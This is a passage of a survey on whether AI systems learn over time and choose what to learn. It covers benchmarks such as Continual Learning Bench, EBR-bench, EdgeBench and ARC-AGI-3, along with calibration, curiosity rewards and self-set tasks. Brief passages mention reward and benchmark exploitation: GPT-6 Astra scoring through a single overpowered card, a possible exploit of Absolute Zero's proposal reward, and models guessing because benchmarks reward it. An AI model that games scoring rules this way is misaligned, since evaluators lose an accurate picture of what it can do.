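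*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* says that over the eight sessions the accuracy of the model in use "only rises". This is true, but partly by luck, because each session started again from the original weights and each submitted edit replaced the previous one. If the session that reached 61.3% had come last, the model in use would have got worse. Choosing the edit with the best result in the reserved check would not have helped, because the 61.3% edit had the best result by a wide margin. The sessions therefore show that the model can improve itself once, but not that its improvements accumulate.

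The results depended heavily on model size. The 2-billion-weight version made no edit. The 4-billion version added random noise that reduced its score to zero in its own tests, and withdrew its edits only at the end. The 9-billion version submitted an edit that reduced its score from 47.5% to zero. Fan and colleagues also overwrote part of one layer with noise in a copy of the largest model, then asked the original to repair the copy. It found the damaged part and raised the copy's accuracy from zero to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for an undamaged model. Because the undamaged model did the reasoning, this was closer to repairing another model than to recovering from damage to itself.

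### Gain

Suppose two systems each build four Tally reports, marked out of 20. The first scores 12 every time, and the second scores 4, 6, 8 and 10. The first is better at Tally, but only the second's scores show learning, with a gain of six points. A benchmark that reports only the average would rank the first system higher, 12 to 7, and hide the second's improvement.

A rising score isn't proof of learning either, because the later reports might be easier. Asawa and colleagues deal with this by running the same system twice on every task, once with everything it has kept from earlier tasks and once with its memory wiped. The gain on task t is

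gₜ = rₜ(with memory) − rₜ(without memory),

where r is the score. If the second system scores 4 on every report with its memory wiped, its gains are 0, 2, 4 and 6, with an average of 3. If it scores 4, 6, 8 and 10 even without memory, the reports were simply getting easier and its gain is zero.

To compare tasks with different scales, Asawa and colleagues divide the average gain by the room for improvement:

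normalised gain = (average with memory − average without) / (maximum − average without).

For the second system this is 3 / (20 − 4), or about 19%. If a system that averages 12 without memory gained the same three points, the result would be higher, 3 / (20 − 12) or about 38%, because it had less left to gain.

Many reported improvements would not pass even a basic version of this test. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, observe that for most methods of improving agents, researchers report a single gain on a fixed benchmark and treat it as a lasting property of the method.

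### What Continual Learning Bench and AgentCL found

Continual Learning Bench has six series of tasks, including software engineering, poker and sales forecasting. Each series contains patterns that a system can discover only by working through it. In one series, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with cryptic names, where electronics prices are in cents and other prices are in dollars. The agent scores higher when it uses fewer queries, so remembering these conventions helps. Halfway through, the database's names and formats change, and the agent has to unlearn some of what it knows.

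Claude Sonnet 4.6, with its full history in context, had the highest normalised gain at 25.4%, meaning it captured only about a quarter of the available improvement. The table compares ways of keeping experience when the model is GPT-5.4.

| What the system keeps | Normalised gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Memories that Mem0 extracts and retrieves | 20.2% | $18.3 |
| Full history in context | 20.1% | $18.4 |
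| Compacted history (OpenAI's Codex harness) | 14.6% | $27.2 |
| A "playbook" revised after each task (ACE) | 8.6% | $62.8 |
| A notepad | 7.8% | $14.3 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context outperforms dedicated memory systems. Their results support this for ACE and the notepad, but Mem0 matched plain context on gain, though with a lower total score. The uncertainty is also large, about nine percentage points either way for the full-history result. None of the systems tested changed its weights, and newer models have since replaced all of those in the table, so the figures are best read as a comparison of methods in early 2026.

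Experience sometimes made results worse. In the poker series, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad won 115 points in total, while the same system without its memory won 317. A plausible explanation is that it drew firm conclusions about its opponents from a few hands. Similarly, in sales forecasting, one agent decided that it had overestimated demand for a bed frame and predicted flat sales for five years. Its next score was slightly lower, so it switched to predicting growth of about 16% a year.

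The benchmark also splits gain into stability and plasticity. Stability gain comes from the first task after the environment changes, when the system has only its older experience. Plasticity gain comes from the tasks after that, when it has had feedback on the new conditions. Asawa and colleagues weight each part by its share of the tasks, so the two add up to the total gain. If Tally released a new version, the first report would measure how much of the old knowledge still helped, and later reports would measure how fast the system adapted. GPT-5.4 with its full history improved while conditions stayed the same, but it had almost no stability gain, meaning it lost the benefit when they changed.

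Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCL*, focus on transfer, the improvement on later tasks that comes from earlier ones. They design some task sequences so that later tasks can reuse parts of earlier solutions, and compare these with ordinary sequences, where reuse may not be possible. For example, the first task in a reusable Tally sequence might be a currency conversion, and a later task might be a report that needs it. If the system does no better on the report, the reason can't be that the tasks were unrelated.

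Good and bad memory methods were hard to tell apart on the ordinary sequences, but easier to tell apart on the reusable ones, in coding, research and reasoning tasks. On ordinary sequences and on separate test tasks, memory often brought little benefit and sometimes made agents worse. A benchmark that strings together unrelated tasks can therefore make a system seem unable to learn when there was little to learn.

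### A board game played over and over

EBR-bench tests whether AI models learn from repeatedly playing Earthborne Rangers, a card-based game about exploring a wilderness. The research organisation Epoch AI chose the game because it is obscure enough that models probably have not memorised it and because it needs little spatial reasoning. Players build a 24-card deck and pursue up to 21 objectives over five in-game days, which takes an experienced person two to four hours.

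Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported the first results. Models played the game 10 or 30 times in a row. They had the rules, a card database and a map, and could take notes. They knew that only the last fifth of their playthroughs would count, so they could experiment in the earlier ones. The scores of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed roughly flat and far below an experienced human player's 20 objectives. Newer models did better than those from a year earlier, but only because they started higher.

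How the models played helps to explain this. When obstacles tire the player, cards leave the deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round this way and gets about 15 rounds a day, while random play loses 3.5 cards a round. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both lost 2.1 cards a round and got fewer than eight rounds a day. The models also experimented very little. There are 32 broad types of deck, but each model used a single type in at least half of the playthroughs meant for exploration, and in some cases in all of them.

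To test whether bad notes were to blame, Epoch AI gave the models a strategy guide with all the advice that one experienced player could think of. The models completed 2 to 3.5 more objectives, but the guide didn't close most of the gap to the expert, as it should have if note-taking had been the only problem. This initially suggested that the models were also bad at following advice. However, a later guide with more specific, step-by-step instructions had a larger effect, so the first guide was evidently part of the problem.

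Epoch AI then introduced a "learning score", which resembles gain. It is a model's best result in the last two of ten playthroughs minus its best result when it has only two playthroughs and must score as high as possible from the start. Both figures are the better of two attempts, so neither benefits more from luck. At the time of the July audit, these scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero.

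In September GPT-6 Astra caused what Epoch AI calls a massive spike in performance by using one card to avoid much of the game's difficulty, including fatigue and slow travel. Earlier models had used the card, but not to its full potential. Epoch AI's best human participant had also exploited it. Epoch AI banned the card on 22 September because it wanted to measure broad learning, not whether a model could find "one weird trick".

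Whether the trick counts as learning depends on how Astra found it. Astra might have recognised the card's power from the database before its first game, which would be good planning. Or it might have discovered the trick through play and written it down for later playthroughs, which would be real, if narrow, learning. The spike is good evidence that Astra was better at the game, but weak evidence that it learned from playing, because either explanation could produce a high score. Comparing ten-playthrough and two-playthrough runs with the card allowed could distinguish between them.

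Better evidence of learning came in October, when Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two in one experimental setting. Other leading models gained two to three objectives. The July headline is therefore out of date. Epoch AI had dropped its 18-playthrough runs in September after finding that the extra practice had little effect, so learning still seemed to level off quickly. Generality Labs had criticised EBR-bench for restricting how models take notes and compact their history, and Epoch AI accepts that the test probably does not measure the most that models could learn.

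### Improving one piece of work

Results on EdgeBench are much more favourable. It has 134 tasks in areas such as science, software, optimisation and mathematical proof, which took human experts an average of 57 hours. An agent has at least 12 hours. It can run unlimited tests of its own and submit its work to a hidden judge that returns scores or comments.

Five models improved steadily on average. Claude Opus 4.8 had 39.0 points out of 100 after two hours, 45.7 after four and 51.3 after twelve. *EdgeBench* fits the averages with the curve

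S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)ᵝ),

where S_max is the highest score the curve approaches, t_mid is the time needed to reach half of it, and β controls how abruptly the improvement comes. The fit is extremely close. A curve fitted to the first six and a half hours also predicted the rest of the run to within about one point.

Progress on single tasks looks much less orderly. In one, an agent had to reconstruct the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. Its best score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 in uneven jumps, with 27 of its 224 submissions improving the score noticeably.

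The curves plot the best score so far, which cannot fall, so they would rise even without learning. For example, a system that is equally likely to score 4, 5, 6, 7 or 8 on any attempt will average 6 however often it tries, but its best score after ten attempts will be about 7.9 on average. ByteDance Seed tested on 17 tasks whether luck over repeated attempts could explain the improvement. Opus 4.8 worked either for 12 hours continuously or in six separate two-hour attempts, each from scratch, of which only the best counted. The continuous run scored 43.0 and the separate attempts 36.1, so luck alone does not explain the improvement.

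*EdgeBench* also compares how much models gain in two hours on 18 tasks where they start from similar scores. The gain rose about eightfold from GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The starting scores were only about 7 points, so the newer models are less likely to have already known the answers.

### Why the two benchmarks disagree

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were tested on both benchmarks in the summer of 2026. They improved for hours on EdgeBench but hardly at all at Earthborne Rangers, so a difference between models cannot explain the different results. The two benchmarks used different harnesses, but Epoch AI saw no significant improvement when it informally tried EdgeBench's harnesses on Earthborne Rangers.

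One likely reason is that an EdgeBench agent keeps its work. A program that runs faster after the third hour is still faster in the fourth, even if the agent has no memory of what made it faster. In the board game everything resets, and only the agent's notes and memory can help it. Similarly, it is easier to improve a Tally report after the manager's comments than to build next month's report correctly at the first attempt.

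The experiment with separate attempts fits this explanation but does not establish it. Starting from scratch deleted both the half-finished work and the record of what the agent had tried, and either loss could account for the 6.9 points. Continual Learning Bench offers a better comparison because its systems keep their experience but face a new task each time. In one series, the agent has to list the radio channels in use after each of 90 scans. Channels that have gone silent still count, so its previous list is most of the next answer. GPT-5.4 scored 46.2 out of 90 with full history and 19.8 without memory. The same system gained nothing from its history in the clinical studies, where it could carry over lessons but had to rework old evidence for each new study.

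Some results fit this pattern less well. EdgeBench includes eight games in which every run is different, and average scores rose there too, although the best-so-far rule accounts for some of the rise. Improving existing work is also not always easy. In *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which has 120 sequences of professional tasks, detailed feedback and one more submission raised the typical system's completion rate by only 5.3 percentage points. The October results also show that Opus 5.5 can apply at least some lessons to a new game.

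The tests differ in other ways too. EdgeBench's judge gives agents feedback on how well they are doing, while players of Earthborne Rangers have to discover for themselves which objectives count. Many EdgeBench tasks also involve programming, for which developers train their models heavily. Epoch AI saw the July result as a sign that models remain limited by what they trained on. The difference between revising work and carrying over lessons is probably a large part of the explanation, but nobody has isolated its effect. One way to do so would be to let an agent work on an EdgeBench task for six hours, delete everything except its notes, and compare its second attempt with that of an agent that has no notes. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) takes a related approach with a sequence of machine-learning research tasks. It separately measures how the material an agent has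 kept changes its starting point, its exploration and its final result.

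## Finding out what one needs to learn

Before Claude Opus 5.5 improved at Earthborne Rangers, people had made most of the decisions about what and how it would learn. Epoch AI chose the game, supplied the rules and fixed the number of playthroughs. A system that can work out what it needs to learn would have to make more of these decisions itself.

### The four steps

Finding out what one needs to learn has four steps: noticing a gap in knowledge or skill, judging whether the gap matters to the goal, choosing experience that would close it, and recognising when it has closed.

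Suppose the Tally report has to include sales in yen and euros. A system that treats Tally like older spreadsheet programs may never notice that it doesn't know how Tally handles currencies. If it notices gaps but misjudges which ones matter, it might spend an hour practising Tally's charts when the report has none. It might choose to learn about currencies but practise on domestic sales, which can't show how Tally handles them. Or it might enter one sale in yen, see a plausible total and stop without finding out that Tally handles euros differently.

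Some experiments described earlier contain real failures of this kind. The models that played Earthborne Rangers chose their practice badly by repeatedly returning to one type of deck. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, the model that submitted a ruinous edit to its own weights did not recognise that its problem remained.

### Calibration

To notice gaps in its knowledge, a system needs some signal of when it is likely to be wrong. Researchers usually study this through calibration, the match between a system's confidence and how often it is right. If a system is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

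To measure calibration, an evaluator asks many questions with known answers and records the system's confidence in each answer. The system can state a percentage, or the evaluator can read off the probability that the model assigns to its answer, or ask the same question repeatedly and count how often the answers agree. The evaluator then groups answers by confidence and calculates

calibration error = Σ (nᵢ / N) × |accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ|,

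where nᵢ is the number of answers in group i and N is the total.

Suppose a system answers 100 questions about Tally. It gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, and 48 of them (80%) are right. It gives the other 40 with 60% confidence, and 24 of them (60%) are right. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

Low calibration error is not enough. This system got 72 answers right. If it had given the same answers with 72% confidence in each, its calibration error would be zero, but its confidence would be useless for deciding what to look up. Evaluators therefore also measure discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The original system scores about 0.62, while the version with constant confidence would score 0.5, the same as a coin toss.

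### What models know about their own knowledge

In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large language models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. They also trained models to estimate, before answering, how likely they were to answer correctly. These estimates rose appropriately when the context contained a relevant document, but were less well calibrated on new kinds of tasks.

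Training a model to be an assistant can damage its calibration. According to OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, the model's calibration error on part of a multiple-choice exam rose from 0.007 before this training to 0.074 afterwards.

Models may guess partly because of how benchmarks score them. Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that most benchmarks give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so a guess can only help. They proposed stating a confidence threshold t and deducting t / (1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With a threshold of 75%, a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses three. A system that is 60% confident expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it does better to say "I don't know", which scores zero.

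In OpenAI's results on a set of short factual questions, its model o4-mini declined to answer only 1%, got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and 26% wrong. The usual scoring, by accuracy, ranks o4-mini slightly higher, although it made almost three times as many errors.

AbstentionBench, a 2025 test from researchers at Meta, includes questions that have no proper answer, for example because a necessary fact is missing. Training models to reason made them 24% worse, on average, at declining to answer. The 2026 dissertation *Metacognitive Skill Learning* still describes current systems as often weak at calibration and at detecting their own errors. It adds that language models cannot yet improve these skills over time without people's help.

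Even a model that did well on all these tests might fail to notice a gap in its knowledge during real work. A calibration test supplies the questions, but in the office nobody asks the system how sure it is about currencies, so it has to raise the question itself.

### Choosing what to find out

Once a system has noticed a gap, it can compare the ways of closing it by how much each would reduce its uncertainty. The standard measure of uncertainty is entropy,

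H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the probability of each possible explanation. The unit is the bit. Four equally likely explanations have an entropy of 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions that each halve the possibilities would identify the right one. The expected information gain of a test is the present entropy minus the average entropy after the test:

gain = H(before) − Σ P(outcome) × H(after that outcome).

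Suppose Tally might convert a foreign sale at the rate on the day of the sale, at the rate on the day of payment, or at the month's average rate. Or it might not convert the sale at all, and add 10,000 yen to the total as if it were 10,000 dollars. The system assigns equal probability to these four possibilities.

One test is to move both dates of a foreign sale by a week and see whether the total changes. It will change if Tally uses either day's rate and stay the same otherwise, so either result leaves two possibilities. The gain is 2 − 1 = 1 bit.

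Another test is to enter a sale of 10,000 yen and see whether the total rises by 10,000 dollars. If it does, which has a one-in-four chance, only one possibility remains and the entropy is 0. Otherwise three possibilities remain, with an entropy of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The expected information gain is 2 − (¼ × 0 + ¾ × 1.58), or about 0.81 bits.

The date test is more informative, but the yen test may still be the better choice. Suppose exchange rates barely moved this month and the manager wants figures to the nearest thousand dollars. The three conversion rules then lead to the same report, so the system only needs to learn whether Tally converts at all. The yen test always shows this, while the date test shows it only if the total changes.

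The difference can also be measured in time. Converting the sales by hand takes 20 minutes and always works, while sending out a report with unconverted sales wastes two hours. Without a test, the system should convert by hand, because trusting Tally would waste an expected ¼ × 120 = 30 minutes. After the yen test, it has to convert by hand only a quarter of the time, which takes 5 minutes on average. After the date test, it has to do so half of the time, which takes 10 minutes on average.

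| Test | Information about which rule Tally uses | Information about whether Tally converts | Average time saved, before the cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the dates | 1 bit | 0.31 bits | 10 minutes |
| Enter a sale in yen | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits | 15 minutes |

A system that maximised information about Tally in general would pick the wrong test here. It has to judge what matters to the goal before it can use the formula well. The formula also assumes that the system has listed the possible explanations and given them sensible probabilities. If Tally converts yen but not euros, neither test would reveal it.

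This kind of choice has been difficult for language models. In QuestBench, a 2025 test from researchers at Google DeepMind, one necessary fact is removed from a problem and the model must choose the question that would recover it. Leading models of the time did well on school mathematics but chose the right question only 40–50% of the time in logic and planning problems. They often chose the wrong question even on problems they could solve when nothing was missing.

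### Curiosity and learning progress

In an unfamiliar environment, a system may not know enough to list the possible explanations. A simpler approach is to reward it for encountering things that it predicts badly. Researchers call this a curiosity reward. In its basic form,

curiosity reward = difference between the predicted and the actual outcome.

The system acts, compares the result with its prediction, and becomes more likely to repeat actions whose results it predicted poorly. As its predictions improve, familiar situations stop producing reward, and it moves on to less familiar ones.

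This goes wrong when something is impossible to predict. The usual example is a television showing random static. Every frame is a surprise, so the system keeps watching and learns nothing. In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of this research, proposed rewarding improvement instead:

learning-progress reward = prediction error before practice − prediction error after practice.

Suppose Tally shows a random tip each time it opens, and the system fails to predict the tip 95% of the time. The system's error rate on ordinary sales entries stays at 1%, while ten practice entries reduce its error rate on foreign sales from 40% to 25%. A reward for surprise would lead the system to reopen Tally indefinitely to see new tips. A reward for learning progress would give it nothing for the tips or the ordinary entries and 15 points for the foreign sales.

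Learning progress has weaknesses too. Measuring it takes repeated attempts, and a skill that the system isn't ready for can look like noise, because early practice brings no improvement. Learning progress also doesn't depend on the goal, so the system would earn as much reward for getting better at Tally's charts as at currencies.

Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, compared 24 rewards of this general kind. Some were for curiosity, broadly defined to include uncertainty and learning progress. Others were for visiting rarely seen situations, or for behaviour that reliably produced distinguishable results. Each agent explored without a reward for any particular task and built a world model, which predicts how the environment will respond to actions. A separate part of the agent then learned to perform tasks inside the world model. Keller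 and colleagues compared the results with those of an agent trained directly on the tasks.

Curiosity-based methods worked best overall. In 25 tasks that involved controlling simulated bodies, many methods matched the directly trained agent. Craftax, a game about gathering materials and making tools, was much harder. When agents worked from images, the best one reached 51% of the directly trained agent's score, and many methods outside the curiosity family did no better than random exploration. Plain prediction error is vulnerable to unpredictable noise but did well in Craftax, probably because the game has little of it.

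The kind of memory used to calculate the reward also mattered. A method called Never Give Up did best in games and tasks where agents worked from images and had to combine simpler skills. It multiplies two measures of novelty, one based on the current episode and the other on the agent's whole history. An agent therefore earns little for going back and forth between two places, even if both are fairly new to it.

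These agents decided where to go and what to try, but Keller and colleagues chose the environments, the reward formulas, the length of exploration and the tasks. The agents had no goal while they explored, so they couldn't judge which gaps in their knowledge mattered.

### Models that set their own tasks

A system can also choose its experience by inventing its own exercises. In Absolute Zero, a method that Andrew Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2025, a single language model proposes programming tasks and tries to solve them. The tasks are to predict a program's output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. A Python interpreter runs the programs to check that each task is valid and that the answer is right.

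The model earns a reward for correct solutions and another for proposing suitably difficult tasks. If it solves a proposed task in a fraction s of its attempts,

reward for the proposal = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1.

A task gets a reward of 0.875 if the model solves it in one of eight attempts, 0.5 if it solves it in four, and 0 if it solves it every time or never. The model therefore learns to propose tasks that it can only just solve. It could exploit this rule by proposing tasks with random answers, which it would occasionally solve by luck, so the method allows only programs that give the same output each time.

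Absolute Zero used no tasks written by people, yet on average its models did better on coding and mathematics tests than comparable models trained on tens of thousands of examples selected by people. The name is an exaggeration, though, because the method started from models already trained on a vast amount of human writing and code. People also chose the three types of task, the programming language and the rule for what counts as a good exercise. The model chose the individual exercises by difficulty, and had no larger goal that might require one skill and not another.

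Odyssey's *Introducing PROWL* describes a similar division of labour for world models of games. One agent searches a game for situations that the world model predicts badly, and a training program turns those failures into new lessons. The failures must occur in the actual game, so the agent cannot invent impossible ones. The agent can find gaps that nobody thought to test for, but people chose the game it studies.

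### A proposal for a built-in controller

*Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) proposes an architecture that would take over more of these choices. It has three parts. System A learns from observation by building a model that predicts what it will observe. System B learns from action by trying things and adjusting to the results. System M, a controller, decides when each of the other two should learn or act and what data they should receive.

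System M would monitor a few summary signals, such as prediction error, uncertainty and recent learning gain, and use them to open or close connections between the other parts. It would not process the images or text itself. For example, the system might start by watching a recording of a colleague using Tally. If its predictions about the discount column stopped improving, System M could switch it to trying commands on a practice sheet, and later replay the stored results to System A for further training.

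Dupoux and colleagues argue that a language model's learning is "outsourced", because people currently work out what it needs to learn. Engineers first train the model to predict text, which is learning from observation. They then train it on ratings of its answers, which is closer to learning from action. They select the data, decide when to switch from one kind of training to the other, watch the measurements and change the procedure when something goes wrong. If the finished model can't handle something, people notice and organise further training.

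The argument describes how weights are trained well, but the claim that deployed models learn "essentially nothing" is too strong, because systems can improve through their context and notes, as the previous section described. Dupoux and colleagues acknowledge several ways models adapt during use, but consider them minor variations on a rigid system.

People are also handing parts of the controller's job to software. *AI Training Manager* (2026) describes software that monitors a training run and makes corrections within fixed limits. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that a researcher gave Sol a loosely specified request to train Luna. Sol had to find suitable settings, choose the processors, start the training and check that it was running properly. An OpenAI researcher said that a team of senior researchers might previously have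 done this work. But a person still decided that Luna needed training, and Sol was managing another model's learning rather than its own.

A controller uses computing power, but *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of such controllers, argues that a controller can save more than it uses, especially when it improves training that benefits a model for the rest of its life. The paper also warns that a model meant to signal when a correction is needed can itself be wrong. System M would have this problem because it relies on the other parts for its signals. If System A were confidently wrong about currencies, System M would get no signal to send it for more practice.

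Kalaitzidis (2026), in *The Evaluation Trap*, objects that System M would not be very autonomous. Dupoux and colleagues propose to fix its basic rules in advance, much as evolution fixes some of an animal's behaviour. It could switch between existing ways of learning but could not revise the rules for switching. Dupoux and colleagues had already argued in a footnote to their proposal that a fixed controller could still support advanced kinds of learning, including learning from other people and from imagined situations. Their argument seems right, but a system with bad fixed rules would have no way to replace them.

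Dupoux and colleagues suggest developing those rules through simulated evolution instead of writing them by hand. Each agent would learn throughout a "lifetime", and a fitness score would then guide the design of the next generation. People would choose only the environments and the fitness score, but these are still large choices because they determine which kinds of learning succeed. The process would also take a very large amount of computation, since each lifetime produces only one result and evolution might need millions of them. Dupoux and colleagues call their architecture a blueprint and think that fully autonomous learning across many areas is probably decades away.

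Dupoux and colleagues suggest counting how many attempts a system needs to learn a new video game, or how many hours of speech it needs to learn a language, and comparing the results with people's. Kalaitzidis also objects that such tests can't show whether the system chose its own data and switched modes by itself. A system following a schedule written by engineers might learn just as fast.

Kalaitzidis recommends comparing the system with others that people control, and treating different behaviour as evidence that the system makes its own choices. This would be weak evidence, because a system that switched at random would also behave differently. The evidence would be stronger if the system learned faster with its own choices than with a fixed schedule or random switching.

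Kalaitzidis also argues that System B lacks a real feedback loop with its environment. This objection is less persuasive because Dupoux and colleagues define System B as learning by acting and adjusting to what happens.

At least one paper reports a partial implementation of the proposal. *TFGN* (2026) calls an extension of its training method the first realisation of the framework at the scale of large language models. In its account, System A predicts the network's own next state, and System M uses the prediction errors to control changes to the weights. This automates a decision about how to learn from incoming data, but it does not give the model a way to seek out the data it needs, which was the purpose of combining observation with action.

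### Induction Labs' terminal model

In November 2026 Induction Labs made a more direct claim, that it had trained a model on experience the model discovered for itself. IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (2026) reports that the model explored a terminal, a text window in which a user controls a computer by typing commands, and learned to predict its responses. The article also reports that the model beat GPT-5.6 Sol on a benchmark called AgentWorldBench-Terminal-V2.

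Induction Labs ran the evaluation itself. The benchmark tests how well a model simulates a terminal, which means predicting what the computer will do. Accurate prediction is useful for planning, but a model could predict well and still be poor at choosing commands to complete a job. The result therefore does not show that the model is a better computer user than Sol.

The comparison with Sol also doesn't show why the new model won. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) introduced Sol in July as OpenAI's flagship model, meant for a wide range of work, whereas Induction Labs had trained its model specifically to predict terminals. That specialised training could explain the win even if the model had chosen its experience no better than a simple script would have. Sol was also no longer OpenAI's strongest model by November, since GPT-6 Astra had come out in September.

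A more relevant comparison from the company is between two ways of exploring. According to IBTimes UK, the company's method, called intrinsic discovery, reached up to five times as many different states as exploration under a fixed policy. This is some evidence that the model's choices made a difference, but it doesn't show that the additional states were useful for learning. A program that printed random numbers would produce a new state every time and teach the model nothing, like the television. To show that better choices caused better learning, Induction Labs would need to train two copies of the same model on equal amounts of experience, one using its own choices and the other a fixed policy, and test both on the benchmark.

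The training stage used no human-supervised data, but people had decided that the model should study a terminal. If the result holds up, it shows that a model can choose useful experience within a subject people picked for it. A system that had to produce the Tally report would also need to discover that it should study currencies.

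## ARC-AGI-3, a test that combines exploring, learning and planning

In ARC-AGI-3, a system has to play an unfamiliar game without knowing what the controls do or what counts as winning, so it must find out what it needs to know before it can plan. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, released the test in March 2026, when every leading model scored below 1%. Less than six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness.

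### The games

A game shows the player a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. On each move, the player presses one of up to five keys, clicks on a cell or undoes the last move. Each game allows some or all of these. Nothing on the grid changes between moves, so taking longer to think does not hurt the player. In the original prompt, AI systems were told only that they were playing a game, that their goal was to win, and how to submit a move.

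Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy so that players can discover the basic controls. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones instead of just getting bigger.

*ARC-AGI-3* names four abilities the games are meant to test: exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution. In a maze with guards, for example, a player might press each key to see what moves, work out how the guards react, guess that reaching a certain square wins, and plan a route that avoids the guards. If a guard does something unexpected, the player has to correct its model and plan again.

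These abilities only partly match the three in the claim that a system can plan and learn what it needs to learn. The games clearly require planning. They also require learning, but only within a game, because official scores come from a system's first encounter with each game and do not measure whether it retains what it learned. The player has to identify what it needs to learn by noticing which rules it doesn't know yet, but all the relevant information is on the grid.

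ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games. ARC Prize has published 25 as a demonstration and keeps 110 private, in two sets of 55. It uses the "fully private" set only for its prize competition and the "semi-private" set to test commercial models, which requires sending the games to the developers' servers. Developers must agree not to keep the data, but ARC Prize acknowledges that some could leak over time.

ARC Prize has given conflicting accounts of whether the public or private games are harder. The April 2026 paper describes the private games as significantly more difficult, while the current testing policy describes the public ones as harder. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which fits the paper's account. Either way, comparing a score on one set with a score on the other is risky.

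### Are the games new, and can people solve them?

To avoid rewarding knowledge picked up in training, the designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". Players need only basic ideas about objects, shapes, simple physics and things that act with a purpose.

The designers also checked that the games differed from one another. If a single program could solve two games and was less than half as long as two separate programs combined, the games were probably too similar. For instance, if each game took a 100-line program, a 90-line program that solved both would suggest that they shared most of their rules. This check cannot measure how much the games resemble whatever a developer used for training, which ARC Prize does not know.

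Another check guarded against winning by luck. Software played each game at random for up to a million moves and was not supposed to win any level after the first. ARC Prize's general limit was one random success in 10,000 attempts at a level, although it tolerated lucky wins on introductory levels. In one game, random play wins the first level once in 355 attempts.

ARC Prize then tested the games on nearly 500 members of the public in San Francisco. In 90-minute sessions, they got one attempt at each game and a $5 bonus for each one they completed. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level.

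ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games does not mean that a typical person solves them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games. All ten people who tried one game completed it, but only two of 14 completed another. Overall, people completed the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. They might have done better with more time or a larger reward, since the typical unsuccessful attempt lasted only about six minutes.

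### How the score works

ARC-AGI-3 scores a system on how many moves it needs as well as on which levels it completes. Moves spent exploring count too, so a system that tries everything blindly scores badly even if it wins. Thinking and running software tools do not count as moves. For each completed level,

level score = min(1.15, (h / a)²),

where h is the human baseline and a is the number of moves the AI system made. If the baseline is 10 moves, a system that needs 10 scores 100%, one that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Without the square, a system that needed twice as many moves as a person would still get half the credit.

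In official runs, ARC Prize stops a system after five times the baseline number of moves, which is 50 in this example. A completed level therefore scores at least 4%, and a system that would have needed 100 moves scores zero instead of 1%.

The paper prints the formula differently, as min(1.15, h / a)², which would allow a level score of 1.15², or about 132%. But the paper's text and ARC Prize's current documentation both cap the score at 115%. The cap prevents a system that finds a shortcut by chance from making up for many poor levels with one very high score.

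Later levels count for more. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. The game score is the weighted average of the level scores, but it cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed:

game score = min(Σ weights of completed levels, Σ weight × level score) / Σ all weights.

The total score is the average over all games.

In a game with five levels, for example, the weights add up to 15. If a system is fast enough to earn 115% on the first four levels but takes twice the baseline on the last, its score is (10 × 1.15 + 5 × 0.25) / 15, or 85%. Under the formula as printed in the paper, it would be 96.5%. If the system fails the last level, it gets 10/15, or 66.7%, however fast it was on the others.

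A system can score 100% on a game without matching the human baseline on every level. For example, it can take twice the baseline on level 1 and still get 100% if it earns 115% on the rest. ARC Prize describes a total of 100% as matching or beating the baseline on every level, which is slightly stricter than its scoring rule.

### Who the "human" is

At launch, the baseline for each level was the second-best human result. This baseline partly measured luck, because in one game players had to make an early choice without the information they needed, and a player who guessed wrong could be unable to match one who guessed right. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records that on 14 April the baseline changed to the median human result and the cap on level scores rose from 100% to 115%. Together these changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

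The paper calls the new baseline the "upper-median best human", while ARC Prize's post on Astra calls it the median. The two are nearly the same. ARC Prize ranks everyone who completed the level by number of moves and uses the middle person's count, or the higher count if two people are in the middle. If four people needed 20, 30, 40 and 60 moves, the baseline is 40, whereas an ordinary median would be 35.

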